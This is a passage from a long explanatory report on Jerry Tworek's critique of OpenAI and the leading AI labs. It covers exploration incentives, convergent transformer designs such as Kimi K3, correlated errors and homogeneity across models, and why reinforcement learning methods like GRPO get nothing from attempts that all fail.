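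The two men do not seem to have disagreed about the goal either. On Unsupervised Learning, the interviewer mentioned that some people had left OpenAI to pursue continual learning and asked Pachocki what he made of the movement. Pachocki said it confused him a little. He agreed that continual learning was essential but said OpenAI was already working towards it.

His reason goes back to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020. Such a model can often do a new task correctly after seeing a few examples in its context, which researchers call in-context learning. Pachocki regards this as a form of continual learning and sees RL as a way to make models better at it. He thought scaling up pre-training and RL had brought the most progress on the problem so far, though he expected more ideas would be needed. Tworek thinks a model has to update its own knowledge when it fails, which learning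 from context alone doesn't do.

Pachocki didn't mention Tworek by name and was speaking some months after the dispute. His answer is still the best support for the anonymous account in the Financial Times, which also described a disagreement about the approach. In Chiang's transcript, he defends on the record roughly the position that unnamed people had attributed to him.

He also said that the head of a research organisation should normally try not to worry much about how good the current model is. But models were about to do much of the research themselves, he argued, so a better model now would speed up everything that came after it. OpenAI was aiming for a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In June 2026, Chen said he thought there were still some new bets to make before models could sustain research on their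 own, but "probably not that many", and little time left to make them.

If that is right, a slow project to replace the transformer is a poor use of scarce chips, since an automated researcher might soon do the same work much faster. But if Tworek is right that current models lack something essential, an automated researcher built from them may lack it too. It could be excellent at improving the existing design and still get stuck on the problem he wants to solve. Delaying work on an alternative until it arrives would then be a mistake.

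### What the reports cannot settle

Tworek's proposal is unpublished. Nobody has said publicly how many chips or people he wanted, how long he expected the work to take, or whether he had early results. It is also unclear whether OpenAI offered him a smaller trial. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the plan Pachocki turned down was strong.

The sources also have their own interests. People close to Tworek would emphasise that the company gave him no chance, and people who sympathised with Pachocki would emphasise the scientific objections. Both could accurately describe what they saw and still leave out something important, such as a compromise that one side rejected.

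A refusal is weak evidence about the company. A laboratory that ranks 300 projects will turn some down, including good ones, however committed it is to long-term research. To show that OpenAI had abandoned such research, one would need to compare how many proposals outside the main approach it funded before 2025 and afterwards. The reports of projects it wound down suggest a decline, but they don't include numbers.

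Tworek was a vice president who had already been right about one widely doubted idea. If he couldn't get the resources for a serious attempt, a junior researcher with a similar idea would probably have had even less chance. Another former senior employee told the Financial Times that the company was willing in theory to support other kinds of research, but that getting resources to them was very hard.

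## What does he say is wrong with the leading AI companies?

Tworek thinks the trouble he had at OpenAI affects the whole industry. In his view the large AI companies have all become conservative, according to Core Memory, which released his exit interview on 22 January 2026. He returned to the subject a week later on the podcast Unsupervised Learning. He never set the argument out formally, but the two interviews together come to this:

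1. Each company has to keep showing that its model is among the best, or it will lose users and struggle to justify its spending on chips. That makes a project that may well fail hard to defend.
2. Each research team has a fixed area of responsibility, so the organisation chart determines what people can study.
3. Researchers earn so much that they are afraid of losing their jobs, and they prefer work that will show results soon.
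4. As a result, all the leading companies refine the same recipe, a transformer trained in much the same way, and hardly anyone looks for a better one.

Tworek told Core Memory that someone who wants to work outside the mainstream of machine learning will struggle to find a place, The Decoder reported. He also thinks groups of researchers drift towards the average opinion. According to *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI*, he considers a hundred people who all think the same thing to be worth about as much as one.

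He named three exceptions, according to the summary of his Core Memory interview. John Carmack, a programmer famous for his video games, is trying to build AI using RL in games, without starting from transformers. Yann LeCun argues that models which predict the next word will never really understand the world. Ilya Sutskever, Tworek's former boss, now runs Safe Superintelligence. The summary gets Sutskever's view backwards, because Sutskever had said two months earlier that an age of scaling was ending and another age of research was beginning. All three have their own companies, so they don't contradict what Tworek says about the big ones.

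### Exploration and exploitation

Tworek thinks the AI industry now spends almost all its effort repeating what already works. He describes this in terms of RL, where a system that learns from its own attempts has to divide them between exploitation, repeating what has worked best so far, and exploration, trying something untested. Someone who eats at her favourite restaurant every night avoids bad dinners but never finds a better restaurant.

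He also said that the conflict has no real solution, because nobody knows the value of what they haven't tried. In simple cases there are good rules, though. A standard one, called UCB1, is to choose the option with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of attempts so far, n is the number made with that option, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The second term is a bonus for options with few attempts behind them. Suppose a laboratory has run 100 projects on transformers with an average reward of 0.6, and four on other designs with an average of 0.2. The transformer gets 0.90 and the alternatives get 1.72, so the rule favours the alternatives despite their poor record. If they kept averaging 0.2, the laboratory would go back to transformers after about twenty attempts.

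In August 2026 Tworek said that OpenAI had seriously tried to replace its architecture only three or four times in seven years. Under this rule, that is far too few attempts to justify giving up. But the rule assumes that every attempt costs the same and that there will be many more of them. A serious test of a new architecture needs a large training run, and Tworek himself compares the cost of big experiments to the budget of a Hollywood film. A company that can afford only a few experiments of that size might reasonably use them to test something else.

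OpenAI did bet on reasoning models in those years, though they still used the transformer. Tworek's count is therefore good evidence that OpenAI rarely questioned its architecture, but not that it had stopped exploring.

### Why airliners look alike

On Unsupervised Learning, Tworek compared AI models to airliners. Most passengers find it hard to tell a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A320, since both are tubes with low wings and an engine under each wing. Airlines want to carry passengers as cheaply as possible, so few would buy an unusual design that burned 5% more fuel. AI companies face similar pressure, he argued, because customers want the best model at the lowest price and can switch whenever they like.

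The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. Airliners may look alike because the design is very good, and AI companies may all use transformers for the same reason. But aircraft engineers can calculate fairly well how a different shape would fly before anyone builds it, while AI researchers have to train a new kind of network, often at great expense, to find out how good it is. AI companies could therefore all settle on one design without knowing how it compares with the alternatives.

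*AI 115 The Evil Applications Division*, a 2025 newsletter, offers a more optimistic explanation. It argues that companies do try new things, and that the others quickly copy whatever works because copying is cheap. Its examples include reasoning models and Deep Research products, which search the web at length and write a report. This would explain why the companies' products look alike without assuming that the companies are timid. Yet cheap copying also reduces the reward for going first, which can be enough to stop companies from exploring.

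### A two-company example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two companies, A and B, share a market worth 100. Each can either refine the current method or move a large part of its computing power to exploration. If only A explores, its model falls behind and B takes customers worth 20 from it. Exploring has a 10% chance of leading to a discovery worth 300, so it is worth 30 on average. But B soon copies any discovery, so each company gets half of that average, or 15.

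| | B refines | B explores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A refines | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 85, B gets 45 |
| A explores | A gets 45, B gets 85 | A gets 80, B gets 80 |

If B refines, A gets 50 by refining and 45 by exploring. If B explores, A gets 85 by refining and 80 by exploring. Either way A does better by refining, and the same is true of B. So both refine and get 50 each, though each would get 80 if both explored. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

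In this example, a company gains from exploring when

s × p × V > c

where p is the chance of a discovery, V is its value, s is the share of that value the discoverer keeps, and c is the value of the customers it loses in the meantime. Here p × V is 30 and c is 20, so exploring pays only if the discoverer keeps more than two thirds.

Companies can split their chips between exploration and their existing work, and one that moved 5% to exploration might hardly fall behind. Tworek also says that most users can't tell the best models apart, and if so, a company with a slightly worse model should lose few customers. His two claims are consistent only if the customers who matter are more demanding than most users, such as programmers who compare models every day, or if the companies are really racing to impress investors.

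### Did Google catch up, or did OpenAI slip?

The share of a discovery's value that the discoverer keeps depends largely on how quickly others can copy it. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, recalls that reasoning models spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within months.

Tworek nevertheless thinks it matters a lot who gets there first. He says OpenAI's early lead in large transformers, and later in RL, brought advantages that built on one another. He compares this to some countries' early lead in making computer chips, which others never closed. This is why he blames OpenAI for Google's recovery. He told Core Memory that OpenAI's head start should have kept it in front, but that it made mistakes and moved too slowly. He also credited Google with many good decisions in the same period.

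This verdict fits poorly with his larger argument that competition discourages exploration. If a well-run company can keep its lead, it keeps most of the value of its discoveries, so competition gives it a good reason to explore. Competition does discourage exploration if rivals can copy everything within months, but then Google could have caught up even without a blunder by OpenAI.

The two views can be partly reconciled, because a company may keep its customers after losing its technical lead. ChatGPT still had hundreds of millions of users long after other companies offered similar chatbots. The advantage of being first with a popular product lasted for years, seemingly much longer than the advantage of being first with a training method. The advantage from a new architecture would probably also be shorter, unless the company could keep it secret.

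### Anthropic and focus

Anthropic had impressed Tworek more than any of OpenAI's other competitors over the previous year. He told Core Memory that it had done remarkable work on coding models and agents with less computing power and a smaller team. A week later he attributed its success in coding to focus, which he thinks explains nearly everything about who wins. He had known Anthropic's founders at OpenAI, and they had always been keen on coding. He said OpenAI had neglected coding for quite a while as it concentrated on its consumer product, and was now working hard to win back the customers it had lost.

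Pachocki gave a similar account on the same podcast that spring. According to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he said that OpenAI had been working on coding products but had treated them as secondary, and that this did not reflect the research organisation's priorities. Most of its work, he said, was on future technology and had become increasingly separate from short-term product plans. Tworek's reply to a question about advertising in ChatGPT suggests a similar separation: "It's a business strategy, and I work on training models."

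If Pachocki is right, competition over products puts less pressure on research than Tworek believes. Pachocki has an obvious reason to say so, as chief scientist. But coding supports his view somewhat, since OpenAI's researchers had been training models to write programs since at least 2021, regardless of what the company was selling.

Anthropic's success is also an odd example for someone who wants more exploration, because focus usually means exploiting what already works. Anthropic picked one valuable use for the standard kind of model and pursued it harder than anyone else. It did benefit from standing out from its competitors, but it differed in what its model was good at, while using much the same method as everyone else.

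Tworek suggested one way this kind of difference could grow. If progress comes mainly from adding training data for particular skills, each company has to choose which skills to pay for, and their models will become less alike. If it comes mainly from research, one breakthrough could improve a model at everything and put its owner ahead of the rest. He didn't know which was closer to the truth. Six weeks before his interview, Unsupervised Learning had released an episode with Edwin Chen, chief executive of the training data company Surge AI, on why the leading laboratories were diverging. Both guests could be right, because models can specialise in different skills and still be the same kind of network.

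### Does high pay make researchers cautious?

Tworek called pay in the industry "pretty crazy these days". He thinks the money makes researchers more afraid of losing their position or getting a bad performance review, rather than more willing to take risks.

High pay should make researchers more cautious when few other employers would match it. Suppose a researcher earning $3 million a year thinks a risky project has a 20% chance of costing her the job. If her next employer would pay $300,000, her expected loss is $540,000 a year. If it would pay $2.5 million, her expected loss is only $100,000 a year.

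Many companies would hire the best-known researchers. Fortune's *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO* (2026) reported that several people left Thinking Machines, the start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, in January 2026, and that some went to OpenAI. A few weeks earlier, Mark Chen had told Core Memory that OpenAI did not match Meta's offers dollar for dollar. Some of those who stayed must therefore have turned down more money, which suggests that pay was not their main concern.

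A less famous researcher may have more to fear, because if she spends two years on a new architecture and it fails, she has little to show her present employer or the next one. Moving is also risky. Tworek said he had rarely seen people have the same impact after changing companies, because so much depends on the culture and structure around them.

How a company pays people matters as well as how much. OpenAI had reportedly just dropped a holding period for new employees' shares. The Decoder thought OpenAI was probably competing for staff, but pointed out that people who worry less about losing their shares have more freedom to pursue unpopular ideas. The change would help most in a researcher's first months, and would do little for someone who has been there for years and is waiting for a much larger grant.

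High pay also makes it easier to leave. A researcher who has saved a few million dollars can spend a year on an idea that no employer would fund. The same salaries might therefore make people more cautious while they work at the big companies and more adventurous after they leave. Tworek managed many of his colleagues, so his impression of them is some evidence of caution inside the companies, but it doesn't cover what researchers do after leaving.

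### Do organisation charts limit research?

Tworek thinks an AI company's structure shapes its research, much as a program built by three teams tends to come in three parts. Teams work separately, each with its own responsibilities, and projects that involve several of them are hard to carry out.

This would be a particular problem for the research he wanted to do. A model that keeps learning after release would need changes to pre-training, RL, and the systems that run the model for customers. Safety testing would have to change too, because the model would keep changing after the company tested it. If four teams each have a veto, or are busy with other deadlines, the project may never start, even if nobody thinks it is a bad idea.

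Yet OpenAI managed a change of this size with reasoning models, which it backed before they had a market. It was already a large company with a very popular product, so neither its size nor its competitors prevented this. Tworek's strongest reply would be that both pressures have grown since then. The hundreds of small projects that Chen describes are a weak test of Tworek's claim, because a project for one or two people can usually stay within a single team.

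### Money for outsiders

Investors do fund different approaches. Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* explains why the venture capital firm backed a young laboratory that wants models to learn from much less data. Another new company, Engram, works on memory and continual learning. Its founders imagine everyone having a personal model that never stops training, according to Sequoia's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

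The two-company example helps to explain why these ideas turn up in start-ups. A new company has no customers to lose, so c is zero. If it only refined the standard recipe, it would have to compete with much richer companies, so its best chance is to try something different. The industry as a whole therefore explores more than its largest companies do.

Tworek might answer that this isn't enough. He suspects that continual learning remains unsolved because it needs large-scale research, which only a few well-funded laboratories can afford, and those laboratories have been working on other things. Start-ups may therefore run short of chips, as small projects at OpenAI did.

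He now has a financial interest in the argument. His laboratory, Core Automation, says it is developing alternatives to pre-training and RL, and architectures that scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. It will recruit and raise money more easily if researchers and investors believe the big companies can't do this work. In January he had no company to promote, though if Zeff's sources are right, he had just lost a dispute over this kind of research. He probably means what he says, since he gave up a senior job to act on it.

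The weakest part of Tworek's argument is its assumption that there is a much better recipe to find. None of the causes he lists can support that assumption, and refining one recipe is a mistake only if it is true. McGrew, who also left a senior research post at OpenAI, thinks the breakthroughs needed for AGI have already been made. If McGrew is right, V in the formula is small, and the companies are sensible to stick with what they have.

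## Are the leading companies' models really alike?

Tworek's complaint that the leading companies all build the same thing combines four claims: that their models share an architecture, that they are trained in the same kind of way, that they behave alike, and that the companies are betting on the same research. Some of these can be true without the others. Two networks with the same design can behave very differently if one learned from English novels and the other from Chinese medical records. Networks with different designs may also behave much alike after training on the same web pages.

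### Published designs

Anyone can compare open-weight models, since their makers publish the weights and usually a description of the network. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, with leading open models from 2024 and 2025 and notes how similar their structure still is. Over those years, engineers found better ways to encode word order and more efficient forms of attention, but they kept the same stack of repeated blocks.

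Each block has an attention layer, followed by a layer that processes each word on its own. Many designers now split the second layer into small networks called experts and send each word to only a few of them. Every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 is a "mixture-of-experts" transformer of this kind, according to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.78 trillion weights and 896 experts. It uses about 16 of the experts, and 104 billion of the weights, for each word or part of a word, according to Tencent Technology's *Understanding Kimi K3's Pre-Training*.

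Companies also borrow parts of one another's designs. Moonshot based its earlier model, Kimi K2, on DeepSeek's architecture, and Zhipu built DeepSeek's form of attention, which needs less computation, into GLM-5, according to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*.

The largest recent departure is in attention itself. Because ordinary attention compares each word with all the earlier ones, a text of n words takes about n²/2 comparisons. That is half a million for 1,000 words and 500 billion for a million. Kimi K3 has a context of a million tokens (words or parts of words), and Kimi's announcement says it relies on a method called Kimi Delta Attention. A layer of this kind keeps a table S of fixed size instead of an entry for every earlier word. For each new word it computes a key k, which works like a label, and a value v to store under it. Leaving out a factor that lets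 old entries fade, it then updates the table by

new S = S + β (v − S k) kᵀ

Here S k is what the table currently returns for that key, so the term in brackets is the error, and β sets how much of it to correct. If k has length 1, β is 0.5, and the table returns 3 when the new value is 5, the stored value moves to 4. The update resembles a small training step, but the table lasts only as long as the context.

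A table of fixed size can't hold everything, so designers usually build hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear, an earlier and much smaller hybrid. Others soon adopted the idea. Upstage's Solar Open 2 has three delta layers for each ordinary one. According to the Chinese-language *Why Do Kimi and DeepSeek Appear in the Same Model Architecture Diagram?* (Li, 2026), 34 of the 45 layers in GLM-5.3-Flash follow Kimi's design, and the model also shows DeepSeek's influence.

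A company close to the frontier has replaced much of the transformer's central operation in its main product, a bigger change than Tworek's description of the industry suggests. But it did so to process long texts with less computation. K3 is still a stack of blocks whose weights stay fixed after release, and Tworek most wants to change that.

Diffusion language models also depart from the standard. They start with a text in which every word is hidden and fill in many words at once over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. Google showed an experimental one, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. LLaDA, a research model from the same year with 8 billion weights, is a transformer like ordinary language models, so it differs from them mainly in what it learns to predict.

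### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full designs of their best models, so outsiders can't check how many layers the models have, what kind of attention they use or what data they were trained on. Any of these companies could be using a hybrid like Kimi's, or a more unusual design, without outsiders knowing.

Indirect evidence suggests that the models are transformers. Tworek says that OpenAI rarely tried to replace its architecture while he was there. The open-weight gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025 are mixture-of-experts transformers.

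The small gap between open and closed models is consistent with this. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to reach scores that closed ones have already reached. By that measure, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. More chips, better data or a few months' extra work could explain a lead of that size without a secret architecture, though the gap doesn't rule one out.

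### Training recipes

Companies that describe their training follow much the same steps. They start with pre-training, then train on examples of good answers, then on the preferences of people or other models, and finally use RL with verifiable rewards. Moonshot's K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion weights, appeared within days of each other in July 2026. Tencent Technology took this as a sign that training at such a scale now has a reusable recipe.

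But even open companies leave out important quantities. Moonshot hasn't said how many chips it used for K3's main training run, how much text the model was trained on or how long the run took. Two companies can follow the same steps with very different data, and the data may affect the result more than the steps do. There is therefore good evidence that the companies follow the same steps in the same order, but whether they use similar data and computing power is nearly untested.

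### Why shared mistakes matter

Researchers who want to know whether models are alike compare their wrong answers, because agreement on right answers mostly shows that both models are accurate. If two models both answer that the capital of France is Lyon, they probably have something in common, whereas they may both answer Paris simply because it is correct.

The table shows two invented cases. In each, two models take a test of 1,000 questions, each with four options, and each model gets 900 right.

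| | Independent mistakes | Many shared mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Only one right | 180 | 100 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 7 | 10 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3 | 40 |
| Same answer overall | 81% | 89% |

Overall agreement rises by only eight percentage points, but the number of identical wrong answers rises from 3 to 40. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. In its simplest form, their measure is

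κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the second case that is (0.89 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.41. In the first case it is zero, even though the models give the same answer four times out of five.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It uses the answers of 71 models on HELM, a public set of test results from Stanford, and of 349 models on a similar set from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company, or built on the same base architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also shared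 more of their mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. The more capable the group, the more its models' mistakes overlapped. Their preliminary analysis also suggested that using Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, may not be enough to make mistakes more varied. That would count against the hope that a new architecture alone will produce a different kind of model, though Tworek also wants to change how models learn.

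By 2026 the pattern had reached much stronger models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better, on 400 pairs where the preferred answer was known. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between their errors was 0.56. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

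n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Someone who consults all three learns little more than from asking one. Leading models from different companies were also about as correlated as three Gemini models, all from Google (0.42 and 0.40), whereas the correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07.

RL doesn't seem to be the cause. When Hossain and colleagues trained small open models with it, the correlation between their errors fell slightly. Shared pre-training text is a plausible explanation, but none of these experiments isolates its effect.

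Faulty tests could also exaggerate the trend. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. They make up 7.5% of the apparent errors of a weak model that misses 400 questions, but up to half of those of a strong model that misses 60. Two strong models that both know the right answers would then seem to share many mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect by randomly flipping up to 10% of their labels. The correlation barely changed, but they used weaker models, for which faulty labels matter less. In Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. Those problems may reflect a shared weakness, or some may be very hard or badly marked.

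People make similar mistakes too, because some wrong answers are tempting, but their errors seem to be much less correlated than the models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. For human forecasters, it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from earlier research on different questions, so the comparison is rough.

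### Do they write alike?

Many requests have no right answer, so researchers compare the models' responses with each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and studied 25 of them in detail, using 50 responses from each model to each request. The researchers turned every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely the lists matched. The average similarity between different models was 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 means identical. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

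Those similarities are far above the roughly 0.11 typical of responses to unrelated requests, partly because two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whatever idea they express. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, though it is smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

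This criticism also applies to the river metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues found it in 80.5% of responses from a newer set of 15 models, which is repetitive. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has shown that a similar number of people would be more original.

Whether models are growing more alike depends on what researchers measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a task that asked for unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between answers from different companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from the *Artificial Hivemind* work, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

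*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 text features, including wording, sentence structure and layout. In five families of open models, the embedding distance between families fell by 10% from 2024 to 2026, in line with Patel and colleagues' result. But the distance grew by 9.6% when content was compared sentence by sentence. Of the 21 features that changed significantly between families, 14 grew further apart. Each model also became more repetitive. At least among the fairly small models compared, the text covered similar topics in increasingly distinctive ways.

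The models' behaviour therefore supports Tworek more clearly on questions that have a right answer. On open-ended requests, the models share themes and favourite ideas, but much of the striking early evidence relied on comparisons with an easy baseline.

### Can users tell the best models apart?

Tworek's claim that most users can't tell the models apart could mean that they can't recognise which model wrote an answer, or that they can't see which answer is better. Recognition should be fairly easy with practice, because Qiu and colleagues found that the ways models open and close their responses were the most distinctive of 25 features. A regular user may recognise a model by how it opens a response without thinking it cleverer than the others.

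Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by blind votes, collects evidence on preference. A user sees two answers without the models' names and picks one. If one model's rating is d points higher, its expected share of the votes is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 20-point lead is expected to win 53% of comparisons, and one with a 100-point lead 64%, so even a clear leader loses many of them. In Tunguz's chart of these ratings, closed models were far ahead in 2023, open and closed models were close for nearly a year after DeepSeek's R1, and closed models moved clearly ahead again around the start of 2026. Voters as a group could tell strong models from weaker ones, but when two leading models have similar ratings, the votes split almost evenly between them.

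A vote can be split even when the voters see a clear difference, because half may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. When Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of many pairs of responses, the judges often disagreed about which was better. OpenAI's blind comparisons of o1-preview with GPT-4o showed that preferences also depend on the task. Tworek is probably right about everyday requests, where any leading model will do, but not about difficult work that the user can check.

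### Laboratories with other bets

Several new laboratories are trying approaches that the large companies don't use in their main products. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million from GV, Sequoia and Index, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. The company estimates that people learn with 100,000 to a million times less data than current models. To close that gap, it may even replace gradient descent, which trains nearly all neural networks by adjusting their weights in small steps.

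Safe Superintelligence has far more money, $3 billion, but says little about its methods. Yann LeCun left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which works on models that predict how a situation will develop instead of which word comes next.

Oak Lab comes from a different tradition. Its founders, RL pioneer Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, want agents to learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far too complex for people to prepare training data for everything in it. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Generating practice data for it would first require an expert who understood the problem, but a drone that learned from its own flights would not need one.

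Dina (2026) reported in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* that Noeri had raised $110 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures, with Nvidia among the investors. One of its two founders, Yejin Choi, co-wrote *Artificial Hivemind*. Noeri's software studies how a company works and then changes the instructions, the tools or the choice of model for each task, and sometimes the models themselves. A person approves every change. Noeri is betting on better use of existing models, including those of the large companies, so it is weak evidence of a search for a new kind of model.

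Tworek's complaint was about the large companies, so these laboratories don't refute it, but their money may buy more than he suspects. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, $180 million would pay for about 10,000 AI chips for a year, if the company spent nothing on salaries. Tencent Technology thinks Moonshot, which built K3, has the equivalent of thousands of Nvidia's Hopper chips. A start-up with similar resources could seriously test perhaps one or two new ideas, whereas Moonshot could build on methods that others had already tested.

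Of the four claims, the claim that the models share an architecture has the best support, as long as "transformer" includes hybrids like K3. The claim that they share a recipe is broadly true, and the claim that they behave alike is true mainly of their mistakes. The claim about research bets is the hardest to judge. It fits what the large companies release, but their products don't reveal what researchers are testing in the hundreds of smaller projects inside OpenAI or in similar projects at its rivals.

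## What does it mean to say that models cannot learn from failure?

Tworek made this claim on Unsupervised Learning in January 2026. According to The Decoder, he said that a model which fails at something has no good way to revise what it believes or to correct its "internal knowledge".

Tworek's claim that models cannot learn from failure could mean that a model cannot correct a mistake while it is still working on a task, that it corrects the mistake but repeats it the next day, or that its training gets nothing useful out of failed attempts. The claim is true in some of these senses and too strong in others.

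### One failed task

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to fix a bug that makes an online shop charge sales tax twice on some orders. The agent is a released model with tools for reading and editing files and running tests. It reads the checkout code, decides that the tax function is wrong, rewrites it and runs the tests. Three of the forty tests fail, and the agent's software adds their error messages to the context, which already contains the request, the code and the model's reasoning.

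The model's next step depends on everything in the context, so the messages can change what it does. It may notice that all three failing tests involve gift cards, open a different file and find the real cause. Reasoning models can often correct themselves like this, and o1 learned in training to change its approach when stuck. *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* therefore goes too far in saying that a model solves a problem with its first approach or not at all.

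Tworek's complaint fits better if the agent never opens the other file. The developer pastes in more error messages, rewords the request and offers encouragement, but the agent keeps going back to the tax function. After ten failures the context is much longer, but the weights that led the agent to treat the tax function as the cause haven't changed. "If they fail, you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly," Tworek said. "Hopeless" seems to describe the person using the models here, though summaries of the interview apply it to the models themselves.

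The next morning, the developer finds a similar bug and starts a new session.

| | During the first session | In the new session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error messages and reasoning in the context | Available | Gone |
| Changes to the shop's code | Available | Still there |
| A note the agent saved about the cause | Available | Available if the software loads it |
| The model's weights | Unchanged | Unchanged |

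Without a note or a clue in the code, the agent is as likely as before to blame the tax function. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares such a model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. A note can save the agent from repeating the mistake, but someone has to recognise the lesson and write it down.

The lesson may reach the weights of a later version of the model, but only months afterwards and mixed with lessons from many other users. The code editor Cursor does something similar more quickly. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed says Cursor collects data from many users of its Tab feature, which completes code as they type, and updates the model on the whole batch. He counts this as continual learning, but he wants to teach his own copy something specific without competing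 with 100,000 other people.

The developer's agent has no built-in way to turn its experience into lasting knowledge in its weights, which is what Tworek seems to mean by "internal knowledge".

### When every attempt fails

A model can learn from failure during training, at least in principle, because training changes its weights. In the 17 × 24 example, the update made the eleven wrong attempts less likely, but it could do so only because the other five were right.

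The reason is the baseline that the training program subtracts from each reward. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the baseline is the average reward of a group of G attempts at the same problem. OpenAI hasn't said whether it uses GRPO. An attempt's advantage is what remains after the subtraction:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

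If every attempt fails, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Each advantage is then 0 − 0 = 0, and the weights don't change, whatever the attempts contained. The same happens if they all succeed, because 1 − 1 is also 0. Some versions of GRPO divide the advantage by the spread of the rewards, but *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the result is still zero. It also notes that the usual charts of a training run can look normal while this happens.

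A single success makes a big difference. If one attempt in 64 is right, the average reward is about 0.016. The right attempt gets an advantage of 0.984, and each wrong one gets −0.016. Training then pushes the model strongly towards the approach that worked and slightly away from each of the others.

How often this happens depends on p, the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all G of them fail is (1 − p)^G, so the chance of at least one success is

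1 − (1 − p)^G

The table gives the results for 64 attempts. Its last column, p(1 − p), is roughly the average strength of the push towards correct attempts. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses this quantity to show that a model learns most from problems it gets right half the time.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 64 | Average push, p(1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
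| 50% | Almost 100% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 47% | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.001 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, it would take 693 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. Smaller groups of attempts make the problem worse. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) calculates that, with eight attempts per problem, most groups contain no useful differences when the success rate is below about 8%.

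Groups like this are common. In *EP-GRPO* (2026), researchers trained a model on mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each, and 58.77% of the training steps produced groups with no differences in reward. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run. The count includes problems the model always got right, so some of the rise may be because it had mastered more of them.

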